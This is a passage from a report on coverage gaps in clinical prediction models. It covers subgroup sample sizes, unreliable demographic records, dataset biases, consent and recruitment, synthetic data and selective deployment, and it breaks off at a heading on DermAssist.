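The next step is to count the sick and healthy patients in each group separately, because a large group may still include very few cases. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, but prefer a calculation for each model. Checking calibration usually takes more patients than checking how well a model ranks them by risk. For a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital, they calculated that 347 patients would be enough to estimate AUROC, but that a precise estimate of calibration would take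 949, about 408 of whom would deteriorate. When they simulated testing a perfectly calibrated model on only 100 patients, the observed rate among those with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from zero to about 30% across samples. These sample sizes are for a whole test, so a developer who wants the same precision in every group needs roughly as many patients in each.

### How many sick patients are enough

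If a model flags a share p of n sick patients, the approximate 95% margin of error for its sensitivity is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.90 and n = 100, this is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 100) = 0.059, or about 6 percentage points. The table also shows how many people a developer would have to test to find that many cases without selecting which patients to include.

| Sick patients in the group | Margin for a sensitivity of 90% | People needed if 20% have the disease | People needed if 2% have the disease |
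|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±11 points | 150 | 1,500 |
| 100 | ±6 points | 500 | 5,000 |
| 400 | ±3 points | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many sick patients. If the group makes up 1% of a hospital's patients, finding 20,000 of its members means searching the records of 2 million people. The formula is also too crude for the smallest groups. For 27 correct answers out of 30, it gives an upper limit of 101%, while a better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of about 74% to 97%.

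A developer can avoid much of this work by looking for known cases, for example in a disease registry. Four hundred registry patients give the same margin of error for sensitivity as 400 found among 20,000 people. But the registry cases may be more obvious than those doctors usually see, and the developer still needs healthy members of the group to estimate the false alarm rate.

Even very large datasets can have too few patients in groups defined by several attributes. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used about 50,000 test admissions to compare the AUROCs of two models that predict deaths in intensive care, within each of 158 groups chosen in advance. Of the groups defined by one attribute, such as age, 75.0% had enough patients for a reliable comparison. The share fell to 31.3% for pairs of attributes and to zero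 for combinations of three. Even the 832 men aged 65 to 79 with a heart diagnosis were too few. The study measured disagreement between models rather than gaps between patient groups, but an audit of one model would face the same shortage.

Unlabelled patients, meaning those without a confirmed diagnosis, can help a little in estimating how well a model performs in each subgroup. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a method that uses several models' scores to estimate how likely each unlabelled patient is to have the outcome. In tests on intensive-care records, it cut the error in estimates of subgroup performance by a factor of 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using labelled patients alone. However, if the same score means a higher risk in one group than in others, the method may miss that difference, which the audit is meant to find.

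Developers can also plan for small groups before training. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, recommend simulating the whole process at several sample sizes and checking performance in each group that matters. In their example, a model of complications in pre-eclampsia, 456 women were enough for fairly stable calibration overall, but the predicted risk for some individual women could fall almost anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on who was in the training data. Riley and colleagues expect that stable predictions in every group may require the largest samples.

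### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

Suppose a model flags 360 of 400 sick patients in a large group (90%) and 24 of 30 in a small one (80%). The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 points worse in the small group to 5 points better, so a serious failure there is still possible. If sensitivity in the small group really is 80%, a test of this size will miss the difference more than half the time.

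According to Roy and colleagues, an audit can find no gap because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small. The result looks the same in all three cases. They demonstrated the second problem using synthetic patient data with a known bias. Their diagnostic tool identified the cause in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong features, it missed the bias without warning in all 48 cases where the model was at fault.

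Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result must be in a group of a given size to count as evidence of bias. For example, if a model flags half of all patients but none of the four in a small group, chance alone would produce that result one time in 16, which is above the usual 5% limit.

Whether an evaluation finds a gap also depends on its criterion. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) treats a difference in sensitivity as substantial only if the two groups' 95% intervals do not overlap. With 100 sick patients in each group and a sensitivity near 90%, the difference would have to be about 12 percentage points, compared with about 8 in an ordinary significance test. This rule reduces false alarms but also makes it easier for a model to pass.

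Testing many groups can produce false alarms, though. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% threshold and none has a gap, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 64%. Small groups make false alarms more likely and can also hide real failures. In Adu Bonsu's simulations with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the procedure still reported a difference 60.6% of the time.

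*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such a group as unresolved and reporting its size, the measured gap, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. It also recommends looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how a patient's group might affect the outcome. For example, small children have a large thymus, which is a good reason for caution with a chest X-ray model trained on adults, even if nobody has tested the model on enough children.

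Ruling out an unacceptable loss of sensitivity takes a much larger test. If the minimum acceptable sensitivity is 85% and the true sensitivity is 90%, a test with about 280 sick patients has an 80% chance of putting the whole 95% confidence interval above the minimum. If 2% of the group has the disease, the test needs about 14,000 people from that group.

### Missing and wrong demographic records

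These calculations assume that the auditor knows which patients belong to each group, but race and ethnicity are often missing or unreliable in hospital records. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) reviews the American evidence. In two large health databases, about a quarter of records had an uninformative entry such as "Unknown". A New York City health system had no race or ethnicity on record for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. Among patients there who reported their own race or ethnicity, 66.5% chose different categories from those in their medical record. Some of these mismatches may be blanks or finer distinctions rather than errors, but surveys at two clinics in the city also found mismatches for 33% and 22% of patients.

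Records of patients' race and ethnicity can be wrong, partly because clerks sometimes guess from a patient's surname or appearance. Many staff feel uncomfortable asking, and in one study 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving the information to a clerk. The errors affect some groups more than others. When researchers compared the records of patients who had been admitted to two hospitals, White and Black patients usually had the same category in both, but agreement was very low for everyone else.

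Errors in demographic records tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, but a third of the sick patients recorded as B really belong to A. The measured sensitivity for B will be ⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 90% ≈ 77%. If A's records are accurate, the measured gap will be about 13 points instead of 20. A larger sample with the same errors will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. Leaving out patients whose group wasn't recorded can introduce a different error. Staff find it hard to collect this information in emergencies, so the patients left out may include some of the sickest.

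Pooling records from several hospitals would give larger groups, but the hospitals' categories often don't match. Tsalidis and colleagues describe an American project that is combining the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients. Some of its hospitals use over 100 ethnic subcategories. Some offer patients a "multiracial" option, while others let them tick every category that applies. A developer usually has to merge such records into the few broad categories that all the hospitals share. Adu Bonsu did this with two intensive-care databases and warns that some patients may be in the wrong category as a result. The databases also used different measures of illness, a weighted index of long-term illnesses in one and a simple count of eight conditions in the other, so a group with the same name was defined differently in each.

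Broad categories also hide differences. Alloula and colleagues cite a study of clinical risk models in which performance often varied more within four common ethnic groups than between them. An audit that compares only the four averages would miss most of this variation. Finer categories would reveal it, but each would contain fewer patients.

### What six echocardiogram datasets can support

*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined six open datasets of echocardiograms (heart ultrasounds). The table shows which attributes were available, including those the researchers added.

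| Dataset | Age | Sex | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMED-2 | Improved by the researchers | Improved by the researchers | Improved by the researchers |
| MIMIC-IV-ECHO | Added from linked records | Added from linked records | Added from linked records |
| EchoNet-LVH | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EchoNet-Dynamic | Yes | Sex or gender, unclear which | No |
| Unity | Yes | Yes | No |
| CAMUS | No | No | No |

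None of the datasets identified transgender or intersex patients, and the four that the researchers used as published came with no explanation of how the demographic information was collected. An earlier summary of TMED-2 listed some patients as "Other". When Feeney and colleagues checked the hospital's records, they found that most of these patients were Asian or had no recorded race. The hospital behind MIMIC-IV-ECHO recorded race at each admission, so one patient could have conflicting entries, and the researchers used the most frequent one.

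Many demographic groups in MIMIC-IV-ECHO are very small. Of its 4,579 patients, four were American Indian and 115 were Asian. The detailed records list 66 of the Asian patients as Chinese, 10 as South-East Asian, eight as Indian and one as Korean, with no further detail for the other 30. South Asians have a higher risk of cardiovascular disease, so the broad category could conceal an important difference, but eight Indian patients are too few to test a model on.

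The researchers then tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. They used TMED-2, which has 599 labelled scans and three overlapping test sets of about 120 scans each. The table shows how well one model, SAMIL, separated patients with any stenosis from those with none.

| Patients | Scans in each test set | AUROC in the three test sets | 95% interval |
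|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100–106 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.98 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Black | 4–5 | 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Asian | 6–7 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.75 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Women | 46–54 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Men | 65–74 | 0.88, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.80–0.99 |

For Black and Asian patients, the interval includes every possible score, so the data are consistent with both a perfect model and a useless one. For Black patients, SAMIL did no better than guessing on the first test set and scored perfectly on the second, so a developer or critic could cite whichever result suited them as proof. PanEcho, the other model, had equally wide intervals for these groups. Both models scored slightly higher for women than for men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Feeney and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support claims that either model is valid for subgroups by sex, race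 or ethnicity.

TMED-2 has only 24 Black patients, and the other datasets can't easily fill this gap. MIMIC-IV-ECHO has 762 Black patients, but its scans have no diagnostic labels. Researchers could try to extract diagnoses from the linked medical records, but this could introduce errors. Only TMED-2 has specific labels for aortic stenosis, so for this disease there are far fewer usable cases than patients.

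### Letting an algorithm find the groups

An audit by age, sex or race finds only the gaps that somebody thought to look for. Algorithmic subgroup discovery instead sorts patients into groups by patterns in the data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried it on a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays from an expanded version of the CheXpert archive. The method has four steps:

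1. A separate network, trained on general images and text, converts each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
2. The algorithm shortens this list and adds the disease model's own prediction for the image.
3. It sorts one set of images into 15 clusters, a number the researchers chose in advance, so that the images in a cluster look similar and receive similar predictions.
4. It assigns a different set of images to the same clusters, and the researchers measure the model's performance in each.

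The clustering doesn't use the correct diagnoses. A hospital could therefore assign new patients to clusters before knowing who is ill.

Nobody knows the true hidden groups in real X-rays, so the researchers first tested the method on X-rays they had altered, adding bright vertical lines, a hospital tag or both to some of them. In the training data, each mark appeared on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of those without, so the model learned to treat the marks as signs of disease. The algorithm had no information about the marks, but it separated the images into those with neither mark, only lines, only a tag, and both. It also revealed larger differences in accuracy than an audit that had information only about the lines. This is encouraging, but the researchers had made the marks very influential, and subtler causes of error may be harder to find.

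On the real images, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered groups, compared with about 80% to 95% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and other findings on the X-ray. One discovered group was mostly heavier men. The model detected only 10% (±10 points) of the enlarged hearts in this group, compared with 47% overall. Another group had unusually many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on 200 images labelled for pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, a gain that could be due to chance.

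The comparison of accuracy ranges makes discovery look more powerful than it is. Because the algorithm uses the model's predictions to form clusters, it tends to group images with high scores. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model classified almost every image as positive, so its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 2%. About 61% of these images did show an enlarged heart, which explains the accuracy of 61%. Knowing that about four in ten of these positive results were false is useful, but it does not identify a type of patient whom the training data missed. That group was also the only one whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images.

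Some groups had no clear explanation. One was not strongly associated with any recorded attribute, and two others had similar profiles but differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity. The groups also depended on the network used to describe the images. A version trained on biomedical data linked four of the 15 groups to lung disease, while the general version linked none, and it failed to pick out the heavier patients.

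Discovered groups are therefore best treated as leads to investigate. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes another method, which repeatedly splits patients by recorded characteristics to find groups whose outcomes differ from the model's predictions. The paper warns that small groups found this way can be unstable, and recommends measuring the gap again in independent data and checking whether the pattern remains when the smallest groups are removed. Bissoto and colleagues took one of these precautions by forming the clusters with one set of images and testing them with another. If the model performs poorly on a group, an expert can then look through that group's images for something the records do not mention.

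No version of this method can find patients who are absent from the data. For example, if an algorithm sorts adults' X-rays into 15 groups, none of the groups will contain X-rays of small children.

### Which gaps can be known beforehand

A completely missing group is often the easiest gap to find, because the developer only has to compare the dataset with the intended-use population. But a developer can know that a gap exists, as Lunit could with children, without knowing whether it matters.

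If a group is present but small, the developer can count its cases and report that the model's performance for that group is unresolved. If nobody recorded the relevant attribute, the gap stays hidden until somebody collects that information, although discovery algorithms may reveal a few such gaps. Confirming them still requires enough labelled cases.

Other gaps appear only in use, because they depend on conditions that did not exist when the developer tested the model. Riley and colleagues describe a COVID-19 model that performed well on 8,239 patients in London, but they say it needs retesting because vaccines and other treatments have since arrived. A hospital may also buy a new scanner, or doctors may use a device meant for adults on a child. Adu Bonsu recommends repeating subgroup audits at every hospital, after finding that an index combining model disagreement with death rates ranged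 from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 sites. Some sites had as few as 50 test patients, so chance probably accounts for part of the range.

Monitoring after release can find some of these gaps, but slowly for small groups. A hospital that sees ten sick patients a year from a group needs ten years to see the 100 required to measure sensitivity to within about 6 percentage points, and by then it will probably have replaced the model. Automatic alarms are not fully reliable either, since in simulations by Roy and colleagues, an alarm threshold that worked for one set of patients often failed for another.

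A developer cannot list every group in which a model might fail. Selective deployment is therefore safer if it limits use to groups in which the model has passed an adequate test than if it excludes only groups in which the model has known problems.

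## The cost and difficulty of collecting data from every group

Coverage gaps are hard to fill because patients can be lost at several stages before their data reaches a dataset. They have to get care, the hospital has to share its data, and many studies also need their consent. The equipment has to produce a usable image or measurement, the record has to be complete enough to keep, and an expert often has to label it. Losses compound across these stages. If 90% of group A and 80% of group B get through each of six stages, the dataset will include 53% of group A but only 26% of group B.

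### Where patients drop out

People who struggle to get care have less complete medical records. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied 134,513 participants in All of Us, an American government programme building a health database of a million volunteers. More than half had delayed care or had trouble affording it in the previous year. For 29 of 37 conditions, their records were significantly more likely than other participants' records to lack a diagnosis they had reported themselves. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing from the records of 47% of those with poor access and 41% of the others.

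Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict type 2 diabetes from the records. It detected 57% to 58% of new cases among people with poor access to care and 66% among the rest. Adding patients' own reports of their conditions largely closed the gap, but few hospitals collect such reports. The paper gives margins of error below one percentage point for these figures, which is hard to believe because only about 310 people in the sample developed diabetes. The margin in each group should be nearer 10 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The evidence that diagnoses are missing from the records is much stronger.

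Even patients who get care may not have their records in the dataset. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that the programme had no health records for 178,331 of 429,995 participants (41.5%). Some had not authorised sharing, some had joined online with no records available, and some hospitals had not yet sent the data. For the others, the programme usually has records only from the hospital through which they joined. Insurance claims could add about 90 diagnosis codes for each participant without records. However, claims lack laboratory results and doctors' notes, can exaggerate illness because of how insurers pay, and may miss people without insurance.

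Differences in who consents can considerably change the mix of patients in a study. In *Decentralized subject recruitment for a prospective community surveillance system* (2025), Takahashi, Wi and colleagues invited 231,099 Mayo Clinic patients to a study of a respiratory virus, and 4.0% agreed. After adjustment for age, sex and socioeconomic status, Black patients had 0.47 times the odds of consenting that White patients had, Hispanic patients had 0.60 times and Asian patients had 0.61 times. At these rates, researchers would need roughly 23,000 invitations to recruit 1,000 White participants and 48,000 to recruit 1,000 Black participants.

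That study also collected samples from people's homes, which may have discouraged some from joining. *Which demographic characteristics are associated with willingness to take part* describes a UK survey in which 56% of participants let researchers link their answers to their medical records, though they had already agreed to take the survey. The groups less likely to join also vary between studies. Women were about twice as likely as men to join the Mayo study, but *A mixed-methods study on the recruitment of patients from ethnic minority groups* reports that men enrolled in research at a higher rate at a London hospital (13.0% of male patients and 8.6% of female patients). Borza, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage*, cite a study at one All of Us site where people from understudied groups were more likely than others to join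 when staff approached them. Low enrolment may therefore depend as much on how researchers recruit as on patients' willingness.

An alternative is to include patients unless they object. *NHS national data opt-outs* reports that few patients in England had opted out by May 2021 and that a large database of British general practice records was still broadly representative. More young adults then opted out in June, apparently in response to a new government plan to collect such records, so this approach depends on public trust. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* considers dropping consent for some studies. Opponents reply that the bias from requiring consent is overestimated and that researchers can correct it statistically, but such corrections do little for a group that hardly appears in the data.

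Some patients are also harder to photograph or scan. In *Retinograd-AI*, Naik, Al-Khuzaei and colleagues (2025) used a program to judge 136,631 retinal images from people with inherited eye diseases at a London hospital. It rated 39.0% of images from patients under 15 as usable, compared with 82.5% from those aged 30 to 50. The figures were 67.7% for Asian patients and 80.2% for White patients. Some of these differences may come from the diseases, since the usable share ranged from 27.1% to 93.1% depending on the faulty gene.

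Discarding poor images removes the affected patients from the data and can make a model look better than it is. In routine screening for diabetic eye disease, 3% to 24% of images are unusable, according to *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*. *From validation to public health impact* recommends reporting these images as a programme outcome, broken down by site, age and other factors, instead of excluding them.

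Developers can also adapt a model to the equipment that poorer clinics own. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes an eye-screening model adjusted for a cheaper handheld camera with lower contrast. The model met all its accuracy targets in a trial of 626 people, and the researchers identified no bias by race, ethnicity or sex. But only about 108 participants were Black, and perhaps 31 of them had the disease, so the trial could easily have missed lower accuracy for Black patients.

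Researchers lose more patients when they keep only "complete" records. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 common filters to four databases with about 12 million patients. Requiring six years of history left only 18% of patients at a Los Angeles hospital. Black patients were the most affected group in three of the four databases. Such filters also favour sicker patients. In *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014), the sickest patients in the comparison had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest. Dropping unnecessary filters costs little, and researchers can count each group before and after each remaining filter, as in a participant flow diagram.

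Expert labelling is often the most expensive stage. Trained radiologists need about 30 to 60 minutes to outline one organ in a three-dimensional CT scan, according to *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025). At 45 minutes each, outlining ten organs in 100 scans would take 750 hours. Flat images are quicker to label. *S-Chain* (2025) estimates 600 hours for three doctors to label 12,000 brain images, or three minutes per image. Translating the dataset's questions and answers took about 100 hours per language, so adding a language can take fairly little time, but it doesn't add patients who speak that language.

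Software can reduce the time needed to label data. *IMVS* (2026) presents a labelling tool that was 22.3 times as fast as outlining everything by hand and 14.4 times as fast as copying and correcting the previous outline. It was the fastest tool on five of eight datasets.

### How one hospital's sample spreads

Convenience sampling means collecting the cases that are easiest to get, often the scans a single hospital already has. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) examines 45 public datasets and describes how the resulting biases build up. The hospital's patients reflect local referral patterns, so a cancer centre may have many tumours but few of the harmless conditions that resemble them. The hospital's scanners leave technical traces that a model can mistake for anatomy. Other researchers then copy the scans into larger collections and often draft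 new labels with AI models, which may have learned from earlier datasets with the same biases.

The 45 datasets contain 47,049 scans, but only 23,746 are original. In one collection of 1,112 scans, 95% came from earlier datasets, and in another of 4,250, all of them did. A developer who trains a model on one collection and tests it on another may therefore be testing it on the same patients while believing the validation is external.

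Danaei and colleagues rated the 22 datasets with at least 100 public cases for seven kinds of bias. They found a high risk of racial bias in 16 datasets and a high risk of selection bias in 15. Selection bias here means that a dataset includes too narrow a range of patients without the disease. Their table rates three datasets as having a low risk of selection bias, although they write that none did.

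Of the 12 datasets with the worst overall rating, 11 came from a single centre. This is partly because the ratings count a single scanner model, or one institution in a racially uniform area, as high risk. A single centre can still produce a good dataset for a narrower purpose. One hospital's collection of 359 children's scans was among the three datasets with the best overall rating.

### Rarity and neglect

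A dataset may contain few cases of a disease from a group because few exist, or because nobody has collected the many that do. Liver cancer is an example of the second problem. Danaei and colleagues report that most cases in public datasets come from Western patients, whose cancer usually develops in a liver already scarred by hepatitis C, alcohol or metabolic disease. In sub-Saharan Africa and parts of East Asia, it often develops in unscarred livers after hepatitis B infection or exposure to aflatoxin, a mould toxin. These patients tend to be younger, and their tumours look different on scans. The collections under review contain no data from sub-Saharan Africa, so a model trained on them may miss the most common form of the disease there.

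Danaei and colleagues argue that a lack of scans is a lesser obstacle in these regions than the difficulty of preparing and sharing them. Hospitals need money and staff to remove patients' identities, arrange ethical approval for sharing abroad, label the images and host them for years. They also have little incentive to do this work, because a model trained on local African data may score badly on Western test sets and attract less attention from journals. Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without sending out their scans, avoids some obstacles to sharing, but someone still has to label the data at each hospital.

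Adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, is so rare that data on it are hard to collect. The public dataset for it has 65 patients, only four of them recorded as stage I. Giving one ordinary hospital more money would hardly help, because if a disease affects one person in 100,000, finding 100 cases takes a population of about 10 million. Researchers have to pool cases from many hospitals, countries and years, and the older scans may differ from today's.

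A single specialist hospital can be a very useful source of data on a rare disease. The London hospital in the retinal study had images from 4,554 people with inherited eye diseases, because such patients travel to it from elsewhere. For a common disease, the same referral pattern would make the sample less typical of people who have it.

A group can also be rare in one place and common in another. The Boston heart-ultrasound dataset in the previous section listed one Korean patient, but hospitals in Korea have many. Their records may supply the missing data, though adding another hospital's data carries the usual risks.

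### A large sample or a planned one

Hospitals can often supply 100,000 existing records for less than it costs to recruit 1,000 carefully chosen people, but the larger sample is not always more accurate. Suppose 10% of a population has a disease, and sick people are twice as likely as healthy people to appear in hospital records. The records will give a rate of 18%, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 people will give about 10%, with a margin of 2 points. Shen and colleagues cite work on election polls and vaccine uptake in which a larger biased sample made the error worse.

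The bias in a convenience sample matters most when developers test a model or adjust its predicted risks. For training, a large convenience sample may still be the better choice, because a model can learn what a tumour looks like from patients who are sicker than average. A sensible compromise is to train on that sample and spend the recruitment budget on a planned test set.

In *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction about disease rates. They prefer equal numbers of sick and healthy patients for training, but the natural disease rate for testing how a model will perform in practice.

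Planning a sample also means choosing how to divide places between groups. Borza and colleagues calculate that a sample of 1,000 people that perfectly matched the US population would include only 18 aged 85 or over. With a fixed budget, oversampling that age group would leave fewer places for everyone else, so it is most worthwhile while the sample still includes few people that old.

### Strategic recruitment in All of Us

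Borza and colleagues tried to balance these aims by changing where All of Us recruits. They divided participants into 60 groups by age, gender, race and ethnicity, then measured how far the cohort was from a target:

distance = Σ p_g × ln(p_g / q_g)

Here p_g is a group's share of the cohort and q_g is its share of the target, which is the US population for representation and a cohort with equal-sized groups for coverage. If a population is 40% young and 60% old, an evenly split cohort has a distance of 0 for coverage and 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.02 for representation. No cohort can reach zero on both unless the groups are equally common in the population.

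This definition of coverage is based on proportions, so it doesn't guarantee enough cases from each group. A cohort of 600 people could have perfect coverage with only ten people in each group.

The researchers simulated recruitment at the programme's 50 hospital sites from 2017 to 2022, keeping the total number of participants the same. An algorithm started with no information about the sites and improved its estimates each quarter, using the people already recruited at each site to predict who was likely to volunteer there. It then divided the recruiting effort among the sites to bring the whole cohort closer to a chosen balance of representation and coverage. In Boston, for example, it assigned more recruiting effort to one of two broadly similar sites because that site attracted more Black participants.

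| Measure | Actual cohort | Simulated cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the US population | 0.183 | 0.151 |
| Distance from equal groups | 1.045 | 0.956 |
| Groups between their population share and an equal share | 35 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Racial and ethnic minorities | 45.2% | 46.7% |
| All understudied groups by age, race or ethnicity | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The gains are modest, partly because All of Us was already doing well. Black participants made up 23.8% of the actual cohort, compared with 13.2% of the population, although Asian participants were under-represented (3.8% against 6.5%). The simulation is also optimistic, because some sites, including ones in New Orleans and Milwaukee, would have had to recruit about ten times as many people as they did. The researchers also chose their target after trying 40, of which 11 beat the real cohort on both distances.

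The data excluded American Indian and Alaska Native participants, so the results don't apply to them. Borza and colleagues also didn't test whether AI models trained on the new cohort work better. Their method is still attractive because it uses existing sites, and a programme could try it on a small scale before moving many staff.

### Privacy and consistent labels

Detailed demographic records make small groups easier to find but also increase the risk of identifying individuals. The All of Us analysis used 60 demographic groups, and participants' addresses fell into 863 areas defined by the first three digits of a postal code. Combining the two gives 51,780 categories for 387,583 people, an average of about seven people per category. Because people are unevenly spread, many categories would contain one person or nobody. Anyone who knew that a neighbour had taken part might be able to pick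 out their record.

All of Us gives researchers these area codes only under stricter access rules. Yang and colleagues used participants' income, education and home address, but through an internal resource that other researchers cannot use. Without this information, outsiders cannot check whether a model fails in poor neighbourhoods.

Linking databases raises a similar problem. Yang and colleagues matched people through encrypted codes made from their names, sex and dates of birth, so the two organisations did not have to exchange these details openly. But the researchers had to leave out 16,594 people (3.5%) who had the same codes as someone else. Shared codes are presumably more common in communities where many people have the same surname.

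Adding hospitals brings in more kinds of patients but makes labels less consistent. According to Shen and colleagues, collaborations between institutions take years of planning, partly to agree on common formats. Labelling instructions and having several experts check each case can make labels more consistent. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialist radiologists from 10 institutions checked labels that a language model had extracted from reports, and three of them reviewed each study.

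Statistical corrections are cheaper but riskier. Sourlos and colleagues discuss ComBat, a method for removing differences between hospitals' measurements. If one hospital treats older patients and the researchers don't account for age, ComBat may remove real effects of age along with scanner effects. ComBat also has to process old and new data together, which makes it impractical for a model that must assess one new patient at a time.

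### Synthetic patients

Some developers fill gaps with synthetic data, which are artificial records or images generated by a program trained on real ones. Sourlos and colleagues cite one study in which synthetic cases improved the overlap between a model's outlines and the correct ones by up to 30%, and another in which synthetic microscope images improved the detection of an uncommon tumour subtype. They add that researchers are still studying the biases such data may introduce.

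These gains are plausible because variety can stop a model from memorising a few images. Duplicating a small group's cases or giving them more weight adds no variety, and Tan and colleagues warn that duplication encourages memorisation. A program that varies the position, contrast or shape of a real tumour can do better if the variations are realistic.

Synthetic data cannot supply facts about a group that are missing from both the original data and anything else developers build into the generator. A generator trained only on adults' chest X-rays cannot learn from them that small children have a large thymus, so developers would have to add that fact from another source, such as a textbook.

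The same limit applies when a group has a few real cases. In the earlier example, 12 of 15 sick patients in a group had a fever, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. If a generator copied the observed rate and produced 10,000 patients, 80% of them would have a fever, and the margin of error would appear to be less than one percentage point. Synthetic patients may still be worth trying in training, but this false precision makes them a poor substitute for real patients in a test.

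### Starting with local data

Another response is to collect data where the model will be used, instead of building one dataset for everyone. Trafton, in *How to help students recognize potential bias in their AI datasets*, interviews Leo Anthony Celi, a doctor and researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who runs events where clinicians and data scientists examine medical databases together. Celi encourages participants around the world to use local data. Many resist because they expect to find out how bad their data are. Celi answers that they need to find out, or they will keep collecting data just as badly.

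Celi's example is MIMIC, a widely used intensive-care database from a Boston hospital that took a decade to get a decent structure. Celi credits the users who kept pointing out its faults, and wants developers to ask who collected the data, with which devices, and which patients never reached intensive care. This is good advice for finding problems, but it doesn't justify using a model trained on bad data before anyone has fixed those problems.

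Some evidence supports the local approach. In Chen and colleagues' review of models in clinical use, models outperformed clinicians only in the country or city where developers had built them. One model described in the diabetic eye-screening review, trained on images from a Chinese population, gave more false alarms for Aboriginal Australians than for other Australians. Local data would at least have revealed the problem, and with enough cases might have helped correct it.

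However, the places that would benefit most may be least able to do this work. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* notes that a rural hospital may have too few patients and too little technical expertise to train a model, adapt one from elsewhere or maintain it. Danaei and colleagues raise the same problem with adapting Western models to local scans and add that technical adjustments cannot correct for a different range of diseases.

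Several small hospitals with similar patients could collect data together. If they can't gather enough cases to train a model, they may still be able to test one. Ten hospitals could collect in one year the test cases that would take one hospital a decade, if they agreed on how to label the cases.

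## When a model with a known gap may be used

Filling a coverage gap can take years. A developer whose model already works for most patients has to decide what to do in the meantime. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, set out three options:

- **Delayed deployment:** nobody gets the model until it works well for every group.
- **General release** (their term is "expedited deployment"): everyone gets the model as soon as it works well for most patients.
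- **Selective deployment:** only the groups in which the model works well get it, and everyone else continues with ordinary care.

Robert Vandersluis works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Julian Savulescu is a philosopher at the National University of Singapore. They use two cases to argue for selective deployment, which means withholding a model from a group it would harm while still using it for others.

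### A breast cancer tool for women

The van der Schaar Lab's *Adjutorium* is an online tool that predicts how likely women with early breast cancer are to survive after surgery and how much further treatment, such as chemotherapy, would help. Its developers at the University of Cambridge built and first tested the model on the records of 395,862 women in the United Kingdom, then validated it externally on those of 571,635 in the United States. The university's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics reports that the tool recommends treatments more reliably than the methods doctors regard as international best practice. That comparison used past patients' records, so it does not establish that women live longer when their doctors use the tool.

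The developers trained the breast cancer model only on women. About 300,000 Americans develop the disease each year, roughly one man for every 100 women, and men who have it are 35% more likely to die of it than women are. Men's hormones differ from women's, and the disease appears somewhat differently in men, so the model's results may be misleading for them.

Vandersluis and Savulescu think the developers were right, for four reasons. Women with breast cancer need help soon. Men lose nothing, because they keep the care they already had. Extending the model to men using sparse data could have led to the wrong treatment for them and might have made it less accurate for women too. Withholding the tool from women until men could use it would be levelling down, which means achieving equality by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else.

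### DermAssist

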